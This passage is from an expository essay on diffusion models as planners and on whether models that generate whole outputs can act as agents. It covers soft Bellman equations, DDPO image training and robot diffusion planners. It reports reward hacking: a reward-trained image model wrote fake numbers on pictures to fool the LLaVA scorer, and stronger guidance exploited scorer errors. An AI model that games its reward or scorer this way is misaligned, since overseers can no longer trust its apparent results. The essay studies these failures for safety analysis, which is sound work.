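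The second program can only do this by looking ahead. Branches A and B carry no reward of their own, so a program that looked only at immediate reward would choose between them with equal probability at the first junction and take Ab only about 42% of the time.

Raising every weight to the same power multiplies all the rewards by that number, which is what a higher guidance strength does.

| Power | Route Ab, drawn whole | A at the first junction | b after A |
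| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.998 |

At power 4, both programs return Ab about 95% of the time because it has the highest reward. If the program that stops at each junction is choosing the best route, it is hard to deny that the other program is too.

### Planning as inference

The same thing works for any number of steps. Let s be a partial route, and let Z(s) be the sum of exp(reward still to come) over all the ways of finishing it. If taking step a earns an immediate reward r(s, a) and leads to s′, the stepwise program takes that step with probability

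exp(r(s, a)) · Z(s′) / Z(s)

Multiply these probabilities along a complete route, and each Z between the start and the end appears once on top and once underneath. They cancel, and what remains is exp(total reward) / Z(start), the formula for drawing the route whole. This is the chain rule of probability with rewards written into it. Taking logarithms, with V(s) = log Z(s), gives

V(s) = log Σₐ exp( r(s, a) + V(s′) )

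Control theorists call this the soft Bellman equation. The ordinary Bellman equation, the basis of most planning algorithms, has a maximum over actions where this one has the logarithm of a sum. V(s) is the value of being at s, calculated backward from the end.

*Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making* (*Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making* (2026)) gives a version with an adjustable strength w and a default policy π₀:

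V(s) = (1/w) · log Σₐ π₀(a | s) · exp( w · Q(s, a) )

Here Q(s, a) is the immediate reward plus the value of what follows. The best policy is π₀(a | s) · exp(w · Q(s, a)), rescaled to form a probability distribution. This is the guidance formula applied to a single step. As w grows, the soft Bellman equation approaches the ordinary one.

This form of control goes back at least to Todorov's *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems*. It considers a process that moves randomly by default and a controller that can shift the probabilities of its next states. The shift adds a cost equal to the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the shifted and default probabilities. The optimal controller makes the probability of each next state proportional to its default probability times exp(−v), where v is the lowest expected cost from that state onward. Todorov observed that when all next states are equally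 likely by default, the value function v acts as an energy.

Todorov then used this to find shortest paths. By default, a walker wanders at random over a grid, and it receives a penalty of ρ for every step it spends away from its destination. As ρ grows, the walk changes from a slightly biased random one to one that follows a shortest path, and the value of each square divided by ρ approaches the length of the shortest path from there. At ρ = 1 his calculation overestimated the lengths, but at ρ = 50 the rounded results matched the true ones.

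Levine (2018) brought this line of work together under the name "control as inference" in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*. He attaches to each step a yes-or-no event, "this step was optimal", which has probability exp(reward), and asks which actions to infer if every step was optimal. In the four-route example, dividing the weights by 5 gives probabilities of 0.2, 1, 0.4 and 0.4. If a large number of walkers turn at random and each is let through with the probability for its route, half of those who get through will have taken Ab, and 60% will have passed through A. Inferring which routes the successful walkers took therefore gives the policy.

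Levine shows that the match is exact when each action always has the same result, but randomness in the environment complicates it. A denoising sampler and a next-word generator both meet the condition, because the "environment" is only the draft or the text so far, which each action replaces or extends.

A model that only samples from a distribution may therefore still be planning, because sampling from a distribution over good routes is the same calculation as planning a route softly.

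### Next-word models as energy-based models

Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, applied this to text. An autoregressive model gives each candidate for the next token a score, q. An energy-based model scores the complete text, and one can always split that score into a contribution r from each token. The two models give every text the same probability if

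q(text so far, token) = r(text so far, token) + V(text so far + token)

where V covers everything that could follow. (The last token has no V term.) Each q corresponds to exactly one r, so every autoregressive model is also an energy-based model. An autoregressive model that matches an energy-based one must already include the future in its score for the next token.

Converting q to r takes much less computation than converting r to q. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a text of 100 tokens, getting r from q takes about five million operations, while getting q from r requires summing over roughly 10^470 possible texts. *Why Energy-Based Models?* (Miranda, 2026) compares this to a debt that the autoregressive model pays off in instalments, one per token, and the energy-based model owes all at once.

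Blondel and colleagues prove that when both kinds of model learn from examples, their best solutions assign the same probabilities, so training a perfect autoregressive model would do the conversion implicitly. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) similarly describes autoregressive models as step-by-step samplers in which a network has learned the probabilities that nobody could compute. It treats masked diffusion, which hides a random subset of the words, as an intermediate case between hiding one word and hiding them all.

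To check the theory, Blondel and colleagues trained both kinds of model on artificial languages tiny enough to compute the sum over all texts. The two reached the same loss, and their loss curves stayed close throughout training. This is a good check of the mathematics but weak evidence about large models. The proof assumes that the network can represent any function it needs. Without that assumption, the proof guarantees only that the divergence between the two distributions is at most 2Tε for texts of up to T tokens, where ε is the largest error in q. With 1,000 tokens and an error of 0.01, the bound is 20, which guarantees almost nothing. Blondel and colleagues also note that the autoregressive network has a harder task, since it must estimate the value of all possible futures from the past alone.

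Their result on reward training matters more for the safety claim. Reward training with a drift penalty aims at the tilted distribution, which is an energy-based model. Blondel and colleagues describe this kind of training as approximating that energy-based model with an autoregressive one. So if a company replaced its reward-trained chatbot with an energy-based model that had the same reward and starting distribution, it would be aiming at the same behaviour. The new model might be easier to inspect or come closer to the target, but the target would favour high-reward outputs just as strongly.

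### Planning a rhyme

It is an empirical question whether real autoregressive models learn to look ahead, and researchers disagree about how far the training encourages it. Some have argued that next-token prediction is structurally short-sighted. Blondel and colleagues answer that the best solution to the training problem does look ahead, so any failure must come from not reaching that solution. *Thinking into the Future*, by Noci, Bachmann and colleagues, objects that the objective forces a model to commit to one token at every step and so prevents it from exploring several plausible continuations. The paper proposes a training method that adds lookahead. These positions are less opposed than they sound, because Blondel and colleagues are describing a perfect network, while *Thinking into the Future* is about the networks people actually have.

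*Autoregressive Modeling with Lookahead Attention* (2023) let models attend to possible continuations before choosing the next token, and these models beat larger ordinary models on several tasks. But on some tasks, the improvement may have come from the extra computation rather than the content of the continuations.

Anthropic found more direct evidence in 2025 by examining the internal activity of its model Claude 3.5 Haiku as it wrote rhyming couplets. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Internal features representing "rabbit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers had guessed that the model wrote word by word without much forethought and looked for a rhyme only near the end of the line.

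When the researchers then suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model's sentence led to "habit" instead. They also injected either "rabbit" or "green" as the planned word in 25 other poems. In 70% of cases the model ended the line with the injected word, often changing the rest of the line to fit. One line that would have ended in "the peaceful night" became "Upon the meadow's verdant green."

This result shows that a model can choose its last word first and still output its words strictly in order, so the order in which a system produces its output is a poor guide to the order in which it chooses that output. The evidence comes from one fairly small model, on a task where the target is a single word only a line away, so it doesn't show how far ahead larger models plan.

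### Steering a noisy draft

In diffusion, the score is defined using a sum over possible endings. The probability density of a noisy draft is a sum over all clean images, each weighted by its probability and by how likely the noise was to turn it into that draft. This density plays the role of Z(s) in the four-route example. It is high for drafts that many likely images could have produced, and the score points toward such drafts.

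Berner, Richter and Ullrich (2022), in *An optimal control perspective on diffusion-based generative modeling*, made the connection precise. They set V equal to minus the logarithm of the density of the draft at each moment, and proved that V satisfies the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation, which is the Bellman equation for continuous time. (V is now a cost, so lower is better.) In the version of the control problem where the designer knows the energy, a random process carries the draft along, and the controller can push it. A push u costs ½‖u‖² per unit of time, and at the end the controller also pays the energy of the finished sample. The best push is

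u = −σ · ∇V = σ · ∇ log p

where σ is the size of the noise. This is the score, rescaled. The part of each denoising step that the network supplies is therefore the optimal action in a control problem, and it points down the slope of a value function. Berner and colleagues also show that the usual lower bound on log-probability, which diffusion training maximizes, is the negative of a control cost.

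For a closely related problem, *Terminally constrained flow-based generative models from an optimal control perspective* (2026) points out that the optimal control is a feedback law, which specifies a push for every possible draft rather than a fixed list of pushes for one run. That makes it a policy in the technical sense. If somebody smudged the picture halfway through, the sampler would continue from the smudged draft.

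Denoising can settle an outcome gradually. Suppose the training data consist of two numbers, −1 and +1, in equal amounts, and the current draft is 0.5. If the remaining noise has a variance of 1, the usual random sampler will finish at +1 about 73% of the time. If the variance is down to 0.25, it will finish there about 98% of the time. Each step shifts the odds without picking +1 on its own, until only one result is possible. This gradualness can't show that nothing gets decided, because people also make some decisions slowly.

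A deterministic sampler, in which the starting noise determines the result, doesn't support the claim much either. A chess program without randomness still selects its moves, even though it always plays the same move in the same position.

A more serious objection is that treating denoising as a control problem only redescribes it. Berner and colleagues acknowledge that their perspective has so far produced new algorithms only when the designer knows the target density up to a constant. An image company has example photographs but doesn't know their density, and for training on examples, the control argument leads back to the standard denoising loss. An ordinary image model therefore ends up with the same weights whether or not anyone thinks of its steps as actions.

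When the energy is known, a diffusion model can be trained on its own runs instead of on examples. Berner and colleagues trained samplers this way, simulating complete runs and adjusting the network to lower a loss totaled over each run. One of these samplers handled a distribution in 50 dimensions with 32 separate peaks. Such samplers still only draw samples, but their training depended on where their runs ended up, much as reward training does. Knowing that a system is a diffusion model therefore isn't enough to tell whether it was trained this way or on examples.

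### Fifty actions per picture

*Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea in a method called denoising diffusion policy optimization (DDPO), which treats generating a picture as a decision problem with 50 steps. At each step, the state consists of the prompt, the step number and the current draft, and the action is the next draft. The reward is zero until the picture is finished, and then depends on the picture and the prompt.

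There was a technical reason to divide the process into steps. Reinforcement learning requires the probability of the model's action, and nobody can compute the exact probability of a whole picture under a diffusion model. But a single denoising step only adds Gaussian noise to a predicted draft, so a simple formula gives its probability. The training program generates a batch of 256 pictures and scores them. It then raises the probability of every step that led to a picture with an above-average score for its prompt, and lowers it for steps that led to below-average pictures.

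Black and colleagues started from Stable Diffusion v1.4, a public image generator, and tried four rewards. The prompts named animals, and for the last reward they also named an activity, such as playing chess.

| Reward | Effect on the pictures |
| --- | --- |
| Small file after compression | No backgrounds, smooth surfaces |
| Large file after compression | Fine noise and sharp edges |
| Predicted aesthetic rating | Artistic drawings in place of natural-looking images |
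| Match between the prompt and another AI's description | Closer to the prompt, usually in a cartoon style |

A network trained on 176,000 human ratings supplied the aesthetic scores. For the last reward, a vision-language model called LLaVA described each picture, and a program measured how well the description matched the prompt. The original model had never succeeded with "a dolphin riding a bike", so training on that prompt alone would probably not have helped. The model improved on it because of what it learned from the other prompts. The effects also carried over to animals and everyday objects that weren't in the training prompts, and to new activities such as taking an exam.

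Black and colleagues compared DDPO with a method that treats the whole picture as one action. That method generates pictures, gives those with high rewards more weight, and trains on them with the usual denoising loss. DDPO did clearly better on the two file-size tasks and on aesthetic quality. Fresher data could explain part of the difference, since DDPO updated the model after every 256 pictures and the other method after every 10,000. But sampling more often helped the other method only up to a point, and it still did worse than DDPO. Dividing the process into actions therefore has a practical benefit for reward training.

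They also compared DDPO with guidance from the same aesthetic predictor, though only on the prompt "wolf". Guidance raised the average rating from the original model's 5.95 to 6.14, while DDPO raised it to 6.63 after scoring 20,000 pictures. Guidance took almost two minutes per picture, compared with four seconds for the model trained with DDPO. The comparison isn't quite like for like, because DDPO had no penalty for drifting away from the original model. But it suggests that a developer who cares only about the score has good reason to train on it.

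### Six turtles

Without a penalty for drift, DDPO optimizes only the reward, and the pictures deteriorate if training goes on long enough. Under the reward for large files, the model eventually produced nothing but noise, which is hard to compress. When Black and colleagues used LLaVA to reward it for drawing a requested number of animals, it learned to write something like the number on the picture, which exploited LLaVA's known weakness for text in images. One image had the words "sixx ttutttas" above eight turtles.

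Cannell had asked why anyone would search a frozen scorer for its defects. Here the developers didn't intend to, but they used an imperfect scorer to reward what they wanted, and training the model on those rewards also meant searching for the scorer's defects. The turtles are also a clear case of what Soares had in mind, even though the model generates whole pictures and started out as an ordinary sampler.

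Black and colleagues reported no general way to prevent this, so they looked through each model's saved versions and picked the last one before the pictures got worse. That works for pictures because anyone can tell a wolf from static. The usual alternative is a drift penalty, but they cite evidence that it may do no better than stopping early.

Later researchers kept the framework. *Understanding Sampler Stochasticity in Training Diffusion Models for RLHF* (2025) describes both DDPO and GRPO, a newer method from language models, and *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses DDPO as its baseline. They ran into the usual difficulties of long decision problems. *RL for Consistency Models* (2024) notes that training is hard with 50 or more steps and a reward only at the end, so it applies reinforcement learning to faster generators instead. In *Reinforcement Learning*, memory limits kept the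 program from tracking gradients through more than two of the steps.

Loss of variety is another recurring problem, and *Avoiding mode collapse in diffusion models fine-tuned with reinforcement learning* (2024) focuses on it. The example of the four routes shows why it happens. At power 4, the program has nearly stopped taking three of them, even though two of those are only moderately worse than the best.

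*Adjoint Matching* (2024) returns to the continuous control problem and explicitly targets the original distribution multiplied by exp(reward). This is the guidance formula again, so even though denoising is framed as a sequence of actions, the target is a distribution over whole pictures.

### A loaded die

The equivalence shows that denoising can be a sequence of decisions in the mathematical sense, but not that a denoiser has goals, because the same description fits almost any random process. For example, a loaded die has no goals, but one that shows six half of the time and each other number a tenth of the time is optimal in the soft sense for a reward of log 5 on six and 0 on everything else. Exponentiating these rewards gives a weight of 5 for six and 1 for each other number, which produces the die's probabilities.

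For a model that only imitates data, the reward recovered this way is just the log-probability of its outputs. Calling this the model's utility function would be misleading, because a sampler doesn't maximize it.

*Destruction is a General Strategy to Learn Generation*, a 2026 blog post about diffusion, uses the equivalence in the opposite direction and proposes to treat reward training as conditioning. The model filters out low-reward outputs instead of searching for high-reward ones. The data and the reward together fix the ideal result in advance, so it doesn't depend on what the model happened to try first. This sounds much less like an agent, but the post concedes that a real program with limited resources still has to explore to find the parts of the target worth learning.

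The filter is also more like a search than the wording suggests. The walkers that survived Levine's filter followed the optimal soft policy, although none of them was trying to.

Whether the reward depends on anything beyond the picture does make a difference. In DDPO's decision problem, a half-finished draft affects only the next draft, and the problem ends when the picture is done. The file-size reward depends only on the picture and the compression program. If someone changed the compression program so that smooth pictures made large files, training for small files would presumably stop making pictures smooth. By Kenton and colleagues' test, the model and its training process would then count as an agent, but one whose only objective is a property of its own output.

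The aesthetic reward also depends only on the picture, even though it came from people's ratings. The rating network stays fixed during training, so the model would learn to make the same drawings even if public taste changed completely. If a company replaced the rating network with a count of how many people clicked on each picture, DDPO's equations would stay the same, because they work with any number as a reward. But training would then strengthen the denoising steps that led to pictures that changed what people did.

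## What diffusion planners do with a reward

While an image generator runs, its drafts affect nothing outside the computer. A diffusion planner uses the same training loss and sampling method, but a robot or program then acts on the result. If generating whole outputs kept a system from being an agent, diffusion planners should not be agents.

### The future as an array

Janner, Du and colleagues (2022) introduced a planner called Diffuser in *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis*. To their knowledge, it was the first use of diffusion models for decision-making. Diffuser treats a trajectory as an array with one column per time step. Each column lists the state at that step, such as the positions and speeds of a robot's joints, and the action the robot takes.

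| Time step | 0 | 1 | … | T |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| State | s₀ | s₁ | … | s_T |
| Action | a₀ | a₁ | … | a_T |

One network learns to remove noise from recorded trajectories, and its loss contains no reward. A second network, the guide, learns to predict the total reward of a trajectory from a noisy version of it. To act, the program runs this loop:

1. It reads the current state and fills the whole array with random noise.
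2. The first network denoises all the columns at once, giving a slightly cleaner draft.
3. The guide's gradient pushes the draft toward a higher predicted reward.
4. The program overwrites the first state with the robot's actual state, so that the plan starts in the right place. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until no noise is left.
5. The robot carries out the first action, and the program starts again from the new state.

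If the user specifies a destination instead of a reward, the program leaves out the guide and also overwrites the last state with that destination. The network then fills in the route between the first and last states, much as an image model can fill in a missing part of a photograph.

Janner and colleagues designed Diffuser to denoise all the time steps together because a decision made now depends on what is supposed to happen later. Physical prediction runs from past to future, but a program that has to pick the next state given both the present state and a destination can't simply work forward in time. Generating the whole output at once therefore makes Diffuser better at choosing actions that lead to a goal.

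Each denoising step compares only nearby columns, but over many steps the whole plan becomes coherent, so Diffuser can join familiar pieces in new ways. After training only on straight paths, it produced V-shaped ones by switching from one path to another where they crossed. Every part of a plan can therefore resemble the recordings even if nobody ever recorded the whole sequence. This weakens the hope that a planner trained on human behavior will only do what humans do.

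The main tests used D4RL, a standard collection of recorded runs from simulated robots, with scores scaled so that a reference expert gets 100. In mazes where the only reward is at the destination, Diffuser averaged 119.5, and IQL, the best earlier method in the comparison, averaged 47.0. When the destination changed from run to run, Diffuser scored 129.4 and IQL 16.9. On simulated walking and running, Diffuser did about as well as other methods, scoring 77.5 against 78.9 for the best. On block-stacking tasks, it scored 54.4 out of 100, and the better of two earlier methods scored 8.1.

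In the mazes, the program generated one plan at the start and followed it without replanning. The recorded runs had gone back and forth between random locations, so they didn't favor the destination, which came entirely from the user.

### Asking for a high return

Ajay, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Is Conditional Generative Modeling all you need for Decision-Making?*, removed the guide. Their Decision Diffuser learns from trajectories labeled with their return, meaning their total reward, on a scale from 0 to 1. In a quarter of the training examples the program hides the label, so the network learns to predict the noise both for runs with a particular return R and for runs in general. The sampler then exaggerates the difference between the two predictions:

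noise estimate = ε(x) + ω · ( ε(x, R) − ε(x) )

Here x is the current draft and ω is the guidance strength, set between 1.2 and 1.8 depending on the task. Setting R to 1 steers the draft toward a run like the most successful ones. The network generates only states, and a second, small network predicts the action that would lead from the current state to the next planned one. The robot takes that action and the program replans.

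Decision Diffuser averaged 81.8 on the walking and running tasks, compared with 75.3 for Diffuser. In a simulated kitchen, where a robot arm has to complete several chores, it averaged 61, compared with 51.2 for the best earlier method. In an open maze, half the recordings went from A to B and half from B to C. When the task was to get from A to C, Decision Diffuser combined them into a route that no recording contained.

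The same method can condition on rules instead of returns. Ajay and colleagues trained a model on block-stacking demonstrations that each obeyed one rule about which block had to be above which, then asked it to satisfy several rules at once. It succeeded about 64% of the time, which is impressive for a combination it had never seen, but a guardrail that works this way would need to be far more reliable.

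Decision Diffuser only generates typical examples of success. It doesn't compute the gradient of a reward or compare plans, so it is about as close as a reward-seeking planner can get to merely generating typical examples.

### Eight actions at a time

*Diffusion Policy* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2023) drops both the reward and the predicted states. Its network learns by imitating human demonstrations, and it denoises a short sequence of actions based on recent camera images. The robot carries out part of the sequence, then the network generates a new one from new images. Executing more actions at a time makes the motion more consistent but slows the robot's reactions, and executing eight at a time worked best for most tasks.

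Across 15 tasks, Diffusion Policy improved on the best earlier methods by an average of 46.9%. On a real robot that had to push a T-shaped block into place and then move its arm out of the way, it succeeded in 95% of trials. The best version of a competing method succeeded in 20%, and the best version of an energy-based policy in 0%. Chi and colleagues blame the energy-based policy's unstable training, which requires estimating the total Z from samples. Diffusion training doesn't require that estimate. The two methods can describe the same distribution over actions, so the difference in results comes from how well each one learns it.

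The robot can reach the block by going around it on the left or the right. Diffusion Policy took each side about equally often and then stuck with it for the rest of the approach. A competing method called BET kept failing to commit to one side. In this experiment, generating several actions together allowed the robot to commit, contrary to the claim people sometimes make that a system that generates its output whole never commits to anything.

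A network that outputs only actions, without predicted states, can still account for the consequences of those actions. Chi and colleagues analyze a simple linear system and show that, to imitate a controller several actions ahead, the network must implicitly learn how the system responds to those actions. The network uses this knowledge to imitate the controller, not to maximize a reward, but a developer who later adds a reward can build on it.

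### Draw many plans and keep one

By 2025 there were many variants of these planners, but little agreement on which design choices mattered. Lu, Han and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Good Diffusion Planner for Decision Making?*, trained and tested more than 6,000 diffusion models to find out. Their best design, Diffusion Veteran, samples a number of plans without guidance, uses a critic network to predict the return of each, and keeps the plan with the highest prediction. As in Decision Diffuser, a separate network turns the first step of the plan into an action.

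| Method | Kitchen | AntMaze | Maze2D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diffuser | 54.1 | 13.3 | 119.5 |
| Decision Diffuser | 65.8 | 3.0 | not tested |
| DQL | 60.3 | 80.5 | 159.8 |
| Diffusion Veteran | 83.8 | 83.2 | 163.6 |

The early planners nearly always failed at AntMaze, in which a four-legged robot has to walk through a maze. DQL, a diffusion policy that generates only the next action and trains on rewards, did better than every diffusion planner at simulated running, where the aim is just to go faster. But the planners did better than DQL when a robot had to reach a distant goal exactly. Generating the whole trajectory therefore helps most with the kind of task people usually have in mind when they talk about agents.

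Lu and colleagues also examined which parts of the plan their network attended to while denoising. In a simulated kitchen, it attended strongly to states about 25 time steps away, whether the plan listed every step or only every fourth. A commenter on *Generative, Episodic Objectives for Safe AI* had worried that distant consequences would shape the plans diffusion planners make. Attention patterns are weak evidence of causation, but these are consistent with that worry, at least over a few dozen steps in this setting.

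Newer systems keep the same parts. The planner in *Cross-Domain Energy-Guided Diffusion Generation for Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a diffusion model to generate several guided trajectories, gives each an energy equal to minus its predicted return, executes the first action of the lowest-energy trajectory, and repeats. *MODIP* (2026) covers ways to optimize diffusion policies with a learned world model. LeWAM similarly combines a flow-matching generator with a world model. A diffusion policy on its own only imitates, but these additions select its actions by their predicted results.

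### Chess without a search program

In Diffusion Veteran, it is easy to see that the critic does the selecting. *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (Ye, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a diffusion model can look ahead without a critic. Its chess program, DiffuSearch, is a small masked diffusion model. It takes a position and starts with blanks for its next move, the resulting position, the opponent's reply and so on. Over 20 passes it fills in the blanks, keeping the entries it is most confident about and revising the others, and then it plays the first move. It learned from lines of play in which Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, had chosen the moves for both sides.

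With 100,000 training games, it did much better than a network of the same kind that predicts only the next move. Adding a conventional tree search to that network hardly helped.

| Player | Elo rating | Puzzles solved | Moves matching Stockfish's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Next move only | 1467 | 20.8% | 36.6% |
| Next move with tree search | 1469 | 20.7% | 38.1% |
| DiffuSearch | 1995 | 58.5% | 48.7% |

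A player with a lead of 526 Elo points would score about 95% of the points in a match. The tree search was weak, with 100 simulations per move and a value network trained on little data, so the result doesn't show that search is unnecessary. Stockfish, which searches explicitly, was rated 2689.

Most of the improvement came from learning what moves lead to, even when the moves in the examples were bad. DiffuSearch therefore contains a world model, although nobody built one as a separate part. In a further experiment with 10,000 training games, a network trained without futures matched Stockfish's move 22.1% of the time. Training on futures made of random moves and random positions barely changed this, at 22.7%. When the moves were still random but the positions followed correctly from them, the figure rose to 39.5%, and with Stockfish's own moves it reached 41.3%.

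An autoregressive network trained on the same futures reached only 27.4%. That comparison somewhat favors diffusion, because the autoregressive network had to output its move before generating the future that might have changed it. A version that generated the future first might have done better. Still, DiffuSearch can revise the move and its consequences in light of each other throughout the process, using only a denoiser, with no separate scoring program or search routine.

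### Turning up the guidance

Cannell thought that unrealistic plans were harmless and that excessive guidance was a badly chosen setting. Published planners provide some evidence on both points, but most of it comes from comparing different methods rather than from increasing the guidance strength on a single planner.

A made-up example shows what to expect. Suppose 90% of a model's plans are ordinary and earn a reward of 1, and nearly 10% are excellent and earn 3. One plan in 10,000 is broken and earns nothing, but the scorer wrongly predicts 6. Multiplying each plan's probability by exp(w · predicted reward) gives these results:

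| Guidance strength w | Broken plans | Predicted reward | Actual reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.01% | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| 1 | 0.9% | 1.94 | 1.88 |
| 1.5 | 5.9% | 2.59 | 2.24 |
| 2 | 26% | 3.56 | 2.02 |
| 3 | 89% | 5.66 | 0.33 |

Moderate guidance nearly doubles the actual reward. With stronger guidance, the predicted reward keeps rising while the actual reward collapses, so a developer who watches only the predicted reward will think the planner is still improving.

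In real planners, whether guidance helps seems to depend on the data. Lu and colleagues found that sampling unguided plans and keeping the best one worked better than guidance in the two mazes, where the recordings include many nearly optimal runs. In the kitchen, where most recordings are mediocre, conditioning on a high return did slightly better. They suggest that a planner needs guidance mainly when good plans are too rare to turn up by ordinary sampling. This fits the made-up example, but it also means that people will be most tempted to use strong guidance for goals that nobody in the data has achieved.

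Ajay and colleagues varied a related setting, the amount of random noise the sampler adds at each step. With the usual amount, Decision Diffuser scored 107.1 on a hopping-robot task. Halving the variance raised the score to 111.8, and removing the noise lowered it to 104.3. Again, a moderate push toward the most probable plans worked better than an extreme one, although the differences are small.

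Guidance can also produce plans that the original model would almost never generate, because the push at each step is only approximate. Lee and Choi (2025), in *Local Manifold Approximation and Projection for Manifold-Aware Diffusion Planning*, identify inaccurate guidance as the main cause of infeasible plans. The guide usually learns the average reward of the clean plans that a noisy draft could turn into, but the exact formula needs the logarithm of the average of exp(reward), which is higher. They prove that for some drafts the resulting error in the push is at least proportional to √d, where d is the number of values in the plan. This minimum error doubles when the plan is four times as long. The errors push the draft away from anything in the recordings, and the finished plan may have a robot passing through a wall.

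After each push, their remedy finds the recorded trajectories closest to the current draft and moves the draft back into the region those trajectories span. *Diffusion Modulation via Environment Mechanism Modeling for Planning* (2026) instead adds a second push, toward plans in which each state plausibly follows from the one before. Both methods may have trouble with new goals. According to *Tree-Guided Diffusion Planner* (2025), trained planners favor familiar trajectories, and guiding them through a new intermediate point often produces a poor or impossible plan.

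Bad plans can also have causes other than guidance. *Diffusion-based Planning with Learned Viability Filters* (2025) notes that diffusion models don't fully satisfy hard constraints, particularly after training on noisy data. *Resisting Stochastic Risks in Diffusion Planners with the Trajectory Aggregation Tree* (2024) points out that random sampling will sometimes produce an unreliable plan. Its method merges many sampled plans into a tree and acts on the parts with the most weight.

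When a planner draws many plans and keeps the one its critic scores highest, that plan may begin with a physically implausible step. *Improving Diffusion Planners by Self-Supervised Action Gating with Energies* (2026) explains that the critic judges how well a plan turns out in the long run, but not whether the robot can carry out its first step. The paper proposes scoring feasibility separately. A search can exploit errors in such a score too, a risk Lee (2023) recognized in *Refining Diffusion Planner for Reliable Behavior Synthesis*. Lee trained a network to detect bad plans and used it to steer the sampler toward better ones, then had to add a safeguard against adversarial guidance from the detector.

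These results support part of what Cannell said, because staying close to the data does make plans more reliable. Janner and colleagues built Diffuser partly because conventional optimizers exploit the errors of learned world models, and they say the resulting plans often look like adversarial examples. When they ran a conventional optimizer on Diffuser's own predictions, it did no better than chance.

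The results don't show that unrealistic plans are harmless. A planner that replans after every action can tolerate an impossible step 20 moves ahead, because it will have drawn a new plan by then, but this doesn't help when the first step is impossible. Decision Diffuser's action network relies on each pair of neighboring states looking like the training data, and Ajay and colleagues warn that it can otherwise choose the wrong action. The robot then makes a movement that wasn't in the plan.

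### Choosing the luck

Generating a whole trajectory differs from choosing step by step when the environment is random. A step-by-step planner chooses an action, and the environment determines the outcome. A trajectory generator produces both together, so favoring high-reward trajectories also favors lucky outcomes.

Suppose an agent can take a sure reward of 1 or a gamble with a 5% chance of 10 and otherwise nothing. The gamble is worth 0.5 on average, half as much as the sure reward. If half the recorded runs took each option, multiplying their probabilities by exp(reward) gives these weights:

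sure reward: 0.5 · e¹ ≈ 1.4

gamble: 0.5 · (0.05 · e¹⁰ + 0.95 · e⁰) ≈ 551

The planner picks the gamble about 99.8% of the time, and the gamble wins in nearly all of those plans. When the agent carries out the plan, it loses 19 times in 20. This happens even though the model's odds are accurate and the scorer gives every finished trajectory its correct reward.

The error grows with the guidance strength. At w = 0.1 the planner gambles slightly less than half the time, so it still makes the better choice more often. At w = 0.3 it gambles 59% of the time, and at w = 0.5 about 84%. Unguided sampling followed by selection has the same problem. One plan in 40 shows a winning gamble, so a batch of 50 plans contains at least one about 72% of the time, and a batch of 200 more than 99% of the time. If the critic's input includes the outcome, it will select a winning gamble whenever the batch contains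 one.

This also complicates the remedy for inaccurate guidance, because a more exact guide can lead to worse decisions in a random environment. Before the draft shows how the gamble turns out, the exact formula gives it a value of about 7.0, the logarithm of the average of exp(reward). The ordinary guide, which Lee and Choi consider inaccurate, gives it a value of 0.5, its true average reward.

Conditioning on a high return shows the flaw most clearly. If someone asks for a return of 10, every matching recording is of a gamble that won. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) showed in *You Can't Count on Luck* that no amount of data fixes this. They studied Decision Transformer, which also conditions on a desired return but generates actions autoregressively, so the problem isn't unique to diffusion. It arises whenever a system selects by outcome without separating what it controlled from what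 it didn't control.

Paster and colleagues prove a condition for when such a system can reliably achieve what someone asks of it. Learning that a run reached the goal must not change the probabilities of the environment's responses to the agent's actions. The goal "choose the sure reward" meets this condition, but "get 10" doesn't. Their method, ESPER, sorts the recorded runs into groups so that knowing a run's group doesn't help predict how the environment responded. It labels each run with the average return of its group and trains the policy to aim for a high average.

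| Task (best possible score 1) | Conditioning on return | ESPER |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gambling game | −0.02 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four against a random-behaving opponent | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| The number puzzle 2048 | 0.57 | 0.81 |

The closest test for diffusion planners comes from Ajay and colleagues, who had a robot push a block and replaced some of its actions with random ones. Decision Diffuser's success rate was 84.7% without interference and 41.3% when 15% of the actions were random. Ajay and colleagues attribute the drop to the planner's inability to tell luck from good actions. But CQL, which doesn't condition on returns, also fell from 73.2% to 42.2%, and plain imitation fell from 55.2% to 15.1%. The random actions made the task harder for all three methods, so it is unclear how much of Decision Diffuser's drop came from mistaking luck for good actions.

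Another remedy is to have the model generate actions without their outcomes. *Cost-Aware Diffusion Active Search* (2026) reports an "optimism bias" in diffusion planners that search for objects. Its planner generates only actions, based on the searcher's current beliefs, and a separate network estimates their return. In the gambling example, a planner that weights each action by exp(w · average reward) takes the sure reward 62% of the time at w = 1 and more than 99% of the time at w = 10, so more guidance now improves the decision.

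Replanning doesn't solve the problem, because the agent has already taken the risk by the time it sees the result. It can also repeat the mistake, since each new plan assumes good luck.

The luck can also lie in how others behave. A planner for a self-driving car that generates the movements of all the cars together, and favors trajectories that save time, would favor those in which other drivers give way. DiffuSearch avoids this kind of error because the lines of play it was trained on show the opponent's best replies. If it had been trained on ordinary human games and then conditioned on winning, it would have generated games in which the opponent blunders. Such errors don't make a planner less of an agent, because it still selects actions for their effects, even though it is wrong about how likely those effects are.

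### What the generator does alone, and what the loop adds

Without a reward guide or a set destination, Diffuser generates a trajectory typical of the recordings it was trained on. It contains no objective to search with, so it isn't an optimizer by Hubinger and colleagues' definition. Nobody has to carry out the plan, so it also has few affordances in LawZero's sense. The claim that generating whole outputs avoids agency is most plausible in this case.

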